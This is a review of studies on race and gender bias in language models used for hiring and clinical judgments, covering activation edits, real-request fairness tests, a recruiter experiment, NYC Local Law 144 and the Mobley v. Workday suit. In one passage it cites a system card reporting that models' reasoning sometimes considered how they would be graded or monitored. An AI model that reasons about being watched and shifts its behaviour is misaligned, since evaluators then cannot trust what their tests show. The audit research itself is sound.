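After the edit, Gemma 3 12B scored 3.7 points lower on MMLU, and its acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points when the prompts included company details. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes in acceptance rate mainly to the correction of bias, but that probably can't fully explain this rise. The largest gaps in the study were about 12 points, averaged over the four instructions against discrimination. Closing a racial gap of that size by raising white candidates to the rate for Black candidates would lift the average by 6 points, and closing an equally large gender gap the same way would add another 6. That total is less than 13.5 points, so the edit seems to have made this model somewhat more lenient towards everyone.

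### A college in place of a name

Karvonen and Marks also tested a proxy for race by anonymising the résumés and adding a line saying that the candidate belonged to a college's "Alumni Tech Network". The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. Howard and Georgetown are in Washington, Morehouse and Emory are in Atlanta, and the researchers considered all four broadly comparable in academic standing. With Meta's company details in the prompt, the models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. The edit removed most of this gap.

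The direction used in the edit came from texts that did not signal race through colleges, so the colleges probably affected the models partly through the same encoding as a name. Swapping the colleges could not have shown this because, as the researchers acknowledge, a college can also signal prestige, region and academic focus. But the edit doesn't isolate race either. If the texts about Black and white people also suggested different social classes, the direction would include class, and the edit would remove part of the effect of class too.

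This kind of edit could help with anonymised applications, which still contain many clues to the applicant's group. Deleting a college's name from an application also removes information about the applicant's education. The edit leaves the name in place and aims to remove only what the college suggests about race.

Reading a model's written reasoning is much easier than examining its activations, but it would not have revealed the bias in these experiments. Other models besides Claude 4 Sonnet also left race and gender out of their explanations. Karvonen and Marks checked explanations from three commercial models in settings where decisions differed between groups, and neither keyword searches nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender. When Ahsan and Wallace strengthened the Black feature, the models' reasons for predicting belligerence never mentioned the patient's race,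 even though the prompt had made them state it first.

### Edits that did not carry over

*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) reports less success with two small models. Nguyen and Tan invented university and job applicants whose names signalled their race. Gemma 2B admitted 62 percent of university applicants with white names and 50 percent of those with Black names.

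One study used distributed alignment search to find where the model encoded race. This method replaces part of the model's activation for one applicant with the same part from another applicant, then checks whether the model makes the decision it would have made if the first applicant had the second one's name. Training adjusts which part to replace so that the two decisions match as often as possible. For admissions, they matched up to 85 percent of the time, compared with about half the time for guessing. The part that worked best for reducing bias had 500 dimensions, about a quarter of the full activation, whereas Karvonen and Marks edited a single direction for race at each layer.

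Nguyen and Tan then replaced this part of every applicant's activation with its average over all races. Their bias score, which measures how much decisions vary with race when qualifications stay the same, fell by 57 percent for admissions and 38 percent for hiring. But after the edit, applicants with white names went from the highest admissions rate to the lowest, at 57.5 percent, and those with Black names had the highest, at 62.75 percent.

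The researchers next applied an edit learned from admissions to three new settings:

| New setting | Bias score before and after | Average acceptance before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring instead of admissions | 7.3 → 2.7 | 66% → 70% |
| Applicant's profile as a bulleted list | 9.5 → 3.1 | 41% → 4% |
| Race stated in the prompt | 22.3 → 4.8 | 54% → 74% |

The bias score fell in every row, but only the transfer to hiring clearly succeeded. With the bulleted list, the model rejected nearly everyone, which left little room for differences between groups. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, replacing the entire activation with an average reduced the bias score almost as much, to 5.1, so the edit may have worked by removing information in general. The transfers worked even less well in the other model, LLaMA 3.2 3B.

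The last row also shows that the direction of Gemma's bias depended on the cue. Gemma had favoured applicants with white names, but when the prompt stated each applicant's race, it accepted 19 percent of white applicants and 57 percent of Black applicants.

Karvonen and Marks knew of these failures and used invented texts to find their directions, partly to test whether an edit could carry over to real résumés. Their edit did carry over. They used larger models and edited every token at every layer, while Nguyen and Tan edited only the last token at one layer. The two teams also used different methods to find the relevant part of the activation, so it isn't clear why Karvonen and Marks's edit generalised better.

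#### Clinical models

Editing the activations of clinical models has worked better for gender than for race. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) found that models encoded gender mostly in their middle layers. Changing activations in those layers altered the patients the models invented and predictions such as depression risk. The encoding of race was more spread out, and the researchers could change it only partly.

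Ahsan and Wallace found that removing a model's internal race features reduced bias in a simple task but had little effect in realistic ones. When they asked the smaller model to invent patients who abused cocaine, 88 percent of the patients were Black. Removing the Black feature lowered this to 46 percent, and an instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered it to 64 percent. The models then judged real hospital notes and pain cases, with the patient's race stated as Black or white. Removing the race features barely changed the answers and slightly reduced the racial gap in only two of five tests. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four tests and overcorrected in the fifth.

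Instructions were much less reliable for Nguyen and Tan. When they told Gemma not to discriminate in hiring, its bias score more than doubled, and several other fairness instructions made it reject everyone. An employer or hospital choosing between an instruction and an edit would therefore have to test both on its own task.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be entangled with medical concepts in realistic cases. Hu, Li and Gao provide some support for this in *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026). They trained probes on three open models' representations of clinical notes and found the words closest to each probe's direction. When the notes stated that a patient was Black, these words included "African" and "black". When the notes gave only indirect cues, such as language or country of origin, they included "Haiti" and "Caribbean". For white patients, the indirect cues produced words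 such as "Russian" and "Moscow". An auditor using this probe might think it detected white patients in general when it mainly detected a connection to Russia.

Hu and colleagues also reversed the effect of individual units that seemed to encode race. This changed some biased predictions, but substantial effects remained.

### From a label to a decision

A model could encode a person's race without this affecting how it assesses their ability. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for a direction in models' activations that represents competence. They averaged the activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic." They then pushed activations along this direction while three models judged 111 résumés for a technology job. Each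 résumé was tested under names that signalled different races and genders. The table shows the share of candidates each model chose to hire.

| Model | Pushed towards novice | No push | Pushed towards expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

The competence direction can affect hiring decisions, but a model may not normally rely on it. In Llama, rejected candidates often scored higher along this direction than accepted ones.

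Fuentes and Mueller argue that a model can represent some groups as more competent than others even when its answers show no difference. Their evidence on race and gender is weak. They write that the internal signals differed between groups in the hiring task, but their detailed results show no significant differences in internal competence scores or hiring rates. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, the average scores for Black and white men and women were all between 67.0 and 67.3. The internal scores and the hiring decisions therefore showed the same pattern, although 111 résumés are too few to rule out gaps of several percentage points in hiring rates.

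In another task, users asked the models questions about work and mentioned their race, gender or income. Competence scores varied more between these groups than the reading level of the answers did, but the differences by race and gender were not significant overall. Income had a clearer effect, which also showed in the reading level of the answers, so it was not a hidden bias.

Wang and colleagues examined how post-training changed the effect of a label inside Olmo 3 32B. They started with two candidates, both white men without disabilities, then changed one label on the first. At each layer, they measured how far this moved the last token's activation towards the answer "1", which selects the first candidate, and away from "2". The table shows the post-trained model's result minus that of its pre-trained version, averaged over 1,770 pairs of candidates.

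| New label | Average over all layers | Final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | +0.094 | +0.267 |
| Black | +0.184 | +0.440 |
| Disabled | +0.049 | −0.083 |

The shifts were close to zero in the early layers and diverged in the deeper ones. Disability also had the least favourable average shift in two other pairs of models.

The signs at the final layer match the behavioural results, in which post-training helped women and Black candidates and hurt disabled ones. This match is weak independent evidence, because the final layer feeds directly into the choice between "1" and "2", so measuring it is close to measuring the choice itself. The earlier layers are harder to interpret, because they could encode a disability without yet favouring either answer, and this measure would miss it. Wang and colleagues also only read the activations here. They would need to intervene at particular layers to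 show where the disability penalty arises.

### From an encoded group to a finding of bias

All these methods require access to a model's activations, which commercial developers rarely give their customers. Karvonen and Marks found gaps in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini but could edit only the open models. Outside auditors and employers whose screening software runs on a commercial model usually have to rely on the model's outputs.

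Even with full access, editing one direction can leave part of a group difference in place. If the group averages differ by 3 in each of two numbers with standard deviations of 1 and 10, the division in step 2 makes the direction point almost entirely along the first number. The edit then removes most of the difference in the first number but leaves about 2.7 in the second, which later layers could still use. Karvonen and Marks also defined their directions only for Black and white people and for men and women, so their results don't show whether the edit would help other groups.

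An edit can also remove information that a good decision needs, such as a patient's sex when a medical model considers the causes of abdominal pain. For this reason, Ahsan and Wallace tried to remove the influence of race from their clinical models only where it was irrelevant. The insurer's fair formula in the red-car example also needs race, because without it one group would pay too much.

There is no accepted rule for deciding when a model's encoding of a person's group amounts to bias. A model needs to encode gender to use pronouns correctly, so a probe for gender can succeed even if the model treats men and women identically. A standard based on probe accuracy would count this ordinary language ability as bias. Interventions on the representation are more relevant because they test whether changing it changes the decision. But a strong enough push along any of many directions could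 change a decision, even if the push is far larger than any a real résumé would cause.

A more useful test is to remove the model's encoded difference between groups and measure how much its decisions change on the prompts an employer uses. If the decisions hardly change, the encoding probably has little effect on those prompts, provided the edit removed most of it. If they change, the auditor still has to check whether the edit also removed relevant information, such as the quality of a college, before attributing the change to race. Internal evidence can also help an auditor choose what to test. For example, if a direction learned from names also responds to colleges, the auditor can add colleges to the next round of swaps.

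## Evidence from systems in use and from legally required audits

Most laboratory audits leave out much of the setting in which a model is used, such as the company's instructions, real applicants and the recruiter who reads the output. Some researchers have added one of these at a time. Gaebler and colleagues used real applications, and Karvonen and Marks used real companies' descriptions of their culture. The benchmark *HALF* (2025) combines real job posts and résumés from a technology hiring platform into 500 pairs. But it signals the applicant's group by adding an opening such as "Arab female software engineer with", which few people would write about themselves.

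Artificial prompts may also lead a model to reason about the test itself. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, a report on the safety testing of a model family, describes how often a model's written reasoning included thoughts about how the model would be graded or monitored. This was very rare when the prompts simulated real use of ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, and much more common in some other tests, especially impossible coding tasks. None of these tests measured bias, but the result is a reason to prefer prompts from real use.

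### Real ChatGPT requests under different names

Outsiders can rarely get such prompts, but OpenAI has many. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) used 1.1 million English requests from ChatGPT subscribers to study first-person fairness, meaning fairness towards the person using a chatbot rather than someone the chatbot is judging. ChatGPT can store a user's name, and at the time it had access to the name in about 15 percent of a user's chats. The researchers had six models answer users' opening messages again with the user's name changed.

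Answers to requests for stories or project ideas can't be compared as "yes" or "no", so another language model read each pair of answers without being told which name had received which. It judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would represent a harmful stereotype and, if so, which answer would go to the woman and which to the man.

One user asked for "ECE" projects, which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose a model picks each meaning half the time, whatever the user's name. In 25 percent of pairs, the woman will get education and the man engineering, which looks like a stereotype, and in another 25 percent the reverse will happen. Eloundou and colleagues subtract the second rate from the first, which gives zero here because chance differences cancel out, as they do in the paired gap.

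In a random sample of requests, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1 percent for every model. The rate was higher for open-ended tasks. When users asked for a story, it was above 2 percent for GPT-3.5-turbo, while the other models stayed below 1 percent on every task. Accuracy and clarity did not differ significantly by gender or race.

The researchers also compared four models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, a part of post-training that rewards preferred answers. The final versions showed roughly 3 to 12 times less bias. Wang and colleagues, however, found that post-training made gender and race matter more in choices between job candidates. The two results are compatible, because training could remove a stereotype from stories while strengthening a preference between applicants.

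The study provides little evidence about hiring decisions, because OpenAI's usage policies prohibited high-stakes automated decisions of that kind. It changed only the user's name, so it could not detect whether ChatGPT responds differently to the way members of a group write or to the topics they raise. The grading model agreed closely with human raters about gender stereotypes but less closely about racial ones. Real prompts are as sensitive to wording as invented ones. ChatGPT's answers to the ECE request varied with the user's name, but changing "5" to "some" in the request for projects removed the difference.

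OpenAI still uses a version of this test, which the GPT-5.5 system card lists and the GPT-5.6 card describes. A user gives a name, such as Ashley or Brian, and then makes a request, such as "Write a fairytale." The test compares only male and female names. It has more than 600 prompts, which OpenAI chose because GPT-4o-mini's answers to them showed a lot of bias. The company divides the result by 10 to estimate the rate in ordinary use. The GPT-5.6 card shows the scores in a chart but does not discuss them.

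A low score on this test is weaker evidence than a low rate in the original study, because a newer model could do well on the requests that caused trouble for GPT-4o-mini and still produce stereotypes on others. Dividing by 10 also assumes these prompts are ten times harder than normal ones for every model. Testing each new model on a fresh sample of real requests would avoid both problems.

### People who receive biased recommendations

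In hiring, a person often reviews a model's recommendation before rejecting anyone. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) cite a 2024 survey in which only 21 percent of companies rejected applicants without human review. They ran an experiment to test whether reviewers correct a biased recommendation.

The researchers recruited people online in the United States and got usable data from 528. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and all four had similar qualifications. The fifth was clearly unqualified, which let the researchers detect participants who weren't paying attention. The candidates' names and membership of student and heritage groups signalled their race.

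Each participant made one set of choices without advice and three with recommendations presented as coming from an AI. The recommendations were balanced in one round, leaned moderately towards one group in another, and included only that group in a third. The moderate lean either matched the preference of the embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan had tested or reversed it.

There were two qualified candidates from each group but only three places, so each participant had to choose two from one group and one from the other. The table shows the share of recommendations that favoured white candidates, then the estimated share of participants who chose two white candidates.

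| Recommendations | High-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% of participants | 41% of participants |
| Balanced | 50% → 49% | 50% → 54% |
| Moderate lean towards white candidates | 74% → 75% | 76% → 70% |
| Moderate lean towards the other group | 26% → 25% | 24% → 23% |
| Only white candidates | 100% → 90% | 100% → 85% |
| Only the other group | 0% → 9% | 0% → 14% |

Participants followed a moderate bias almost exactly and resisted an extreme one only a little. Even choosing two white candidates and one other has a large effect on interview rates. If 90 percent of participants do so, white candidates get an interview 95 percent of the time and the others 55 percent, an impact ratio of 0.58. If 75 percent do so, the rates are 87.5 and 62.5 percent and the ratio is 0.71. Both ratios are below the 80 percent rule of thumb.

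The AI's recommendations influenced even participants who rated them as poor. Their chance of favouring white candidates for high-paid jobs was about 45 percent lower when the AI recommended only the other group than when it gave no advice. Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations. This seemed to shift their choices against the usual stereotypes by about 13 percent, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

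The experiment probably overstates how often a recruiter would follow such advice. The four main candidates were about equally good, so participants could use the recommendation to break a tie without choosing a worse candidate. A recruiter might well object if software recommended a weak candidate over a strong one. Wilson and colleagues also excluded the 345 of 2,300 trials in which someone chose the unqualified candidate. The AI never recommended that candidate, so the exclusions may have removed some of the people least inclined to follow it. The participants also had no real vacancy to fill, although an exploratory analysis found no sign that hiring experience made a difference.

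#### From the recommendation to the interview

An audit of the model alone cannot measure what the recruiter does next. Suppose software recommends 60 percent of Greens and 50 percent of Blues, and a recruiter interviews 80 percent of the people it recommends and 20 percent of the rest. The interview rates are then

- Greens: 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 56%
- Blues: 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%

The gap has shrunk from ten points to six. But if the recruiter is more sceptical of recommended Blues and interviews only 70 percent of them, their interview rate falls to 45 percent and the gap grows to 11 points. An audit of the software alone would measure a gap of ten points in both cases. To measure the gap that applicants experience, an auditor has to record the recruiter's decisions too, or test the recruiter and the software together on counterfactual pairs.

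### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 requires evidence from real applicants, though mainly about the software employers use. The law covers automated tools that replace or substantially assist an employer's judgement. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that employers must have such a tool independently audited every year, publish the results and tell candidates that they use it. Employers who violate the law face civil penalties.

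Under the city's rules, the auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. In an invented example, a tool screens 850 applicants:

| Group | Applicants | Passed | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 100 | 35 | 35% | 1.00 |
| White | 400 | 120 | 30% | 0.86 |
| Black | 150 | 36 | 24% | 0.69 |
| Hispanic | 200 | 45 | 22.5% | 0.64 |

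Each group's ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, here 35 percent, so a small group with the highest rate can affect every group's result. If five fewer Asian applicants had passed, the highest rate would have been 30 percent, and the ratio for Black applicants would have risen from 0.69 to 0.80 even though their own selection rate stayed the same.

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can miss a gap among the highest scorers. If an employer interviews only the top 10 percent, two groups can have equal shares above the median while one of them gets most of the interviews. In the Texas teaching applications, even which racial group did better depended on the cut-off.

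Testing combinations of race and sex could expose a tool that rejects only Black women. However, the auditor may leave out any category with less than 2 percent of the data, and the ratios exclude applicants who do not state their race or sex. Local Law 144 also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer who publishes a ratio of 0.64 has complied, though the result might help someone suing under another law.

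#### What the state's review found

In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). According to RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, whereas the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one.

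According to a newsletter about the review that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department had particular trouble when an employer neither disclosed its use of AI nor posted an audit. From outside, such an employer looks the same as one that doesn't use AI. Employers with the worst results also have the strongest reason not to publish them, so the published ratios are a poor guide to hiring software across the city.

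### Passing one audit and failing the other

Even with full compliance, impact ratios would not replace substitution audits. The invented filter that required unbroken employment passed every name swap but had an impact ratio of 0.67. A tool can also fail name swaps and still have an acceptable impact ratio.

Suppose 100 Greens and 100 Blues apply, and 40 Greens and 50 Blues are qualified. The tool accepts every qualified Green but rejects one in five qualified people with a Blue name. It accepts 40 people from each group, so the impact ratio is 1, because the larger number of qualified Blues offsets the penalty. If an auditor then runs all 200 files under both kinds of name, the tool accepts 90 with Green names and 72 with Blue names, a paired gap of nine percentage points.

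A low impact ratio doesn't show why one group did worse, so an auditor who finds a low ratio still needs to swap names and proxies to look for the cause.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most prominent American lawsuit over hiring software is mainly about effects on real applicants, which a name swap cannot measure. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says its screening tools led employers to reject him for more than 100 jobs. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in Northern California dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let other claims proceed, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*.

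On May 16, 2025, the court in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025) preliminarily approved a collective action on the age discrimination claim, which allows other applicants to join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that Judge Lin saw the critical issue as whether the system has a disparate impact on applicants over 40. Workday objected that its tools could affect applicants differently at different employers. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains that the judge rejected this as a reason to prevent a collective action, because the plaintiffs had alleged a single policy of using Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen people.

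Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts had taken that view, but Lin disagreed. A July 6, 2026 entry in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* case history reports that she also refused to let Workday appeal the ruling immediately.

On June 22, 2026, Lin mostly denied Workday's further motion to dismiss. Maatman, Brown and Underwood write in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that claims under California's employment discrimination law can proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from the state. The ruling matters to many plaintiffs who neither live in California nor applied for jobs there. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports that disability claims under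 federal law also survived, while the judge dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. No court has yet ruled on whether Workday's tools discriminate, and Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* emphasizes that the June decision was largely procedural.

Workday denies the allegations and told ITPro that its software assesses candidates' qualifications and ignores protected traits such as age or race. If so, its tools might pass a name-swap test, but that would not refute the claim of disparate impact. The plaintiffs allege that the software uses "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment, which can result from illness or disability. Using such gaps would be much like applying the hypothetical filter on unbroken employment.

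The main evidence on the age claim would be how often Workday's tools advanced real applicants under and over 40 for comparable jobs. If the rates differed, swaps could help explain why. An expert could add a gap to a work history, or move a graduation date back 20 years, and measure the change in score. If the change were large, the expert would then need to check whether the feature predicts job performance. New York's audits would not help much, because they cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability.

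Workday also says that its customers "maintain full control" of hiring. The experiment by Wilson and colleagues gives reason to doubt that recruiters with formal control correct biased recommendations, but it did not test Workday's software or customers. Records of how often recruiters overrode the software, and for which applicants, would be much better evidence.

### Hiring systems under the EU AI Act

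The European Union's AI Act puts more emphasis on human review. It classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Providers of such systems will have to examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Employers will have to assign competent people to oversee the systems and tell applicants about their use. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for hiring systems.

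The Act doesn't require an impact ratio or a substitution audit. A provider could use swaps to test for disparate treatment before any employer buys the product. Calculating impact ratios requires applicants' demographic data, and many European employers don't collect data on ethnicity, so a swap may sometimes be the only practical test.

Neither test would show whether human oversight works. The Act addresses part of the problem by requiring that overseers be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. In Brookings' *AI’s threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, researchers who ran the experiment with biased recommendations argue that rules requiring a human in the loop are not enough, because people cannot adequately identify and correct the bias. An employer could check this by giving its own recruiters some deliberately biased recommendations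 on invented applicants and counting how many they correct.
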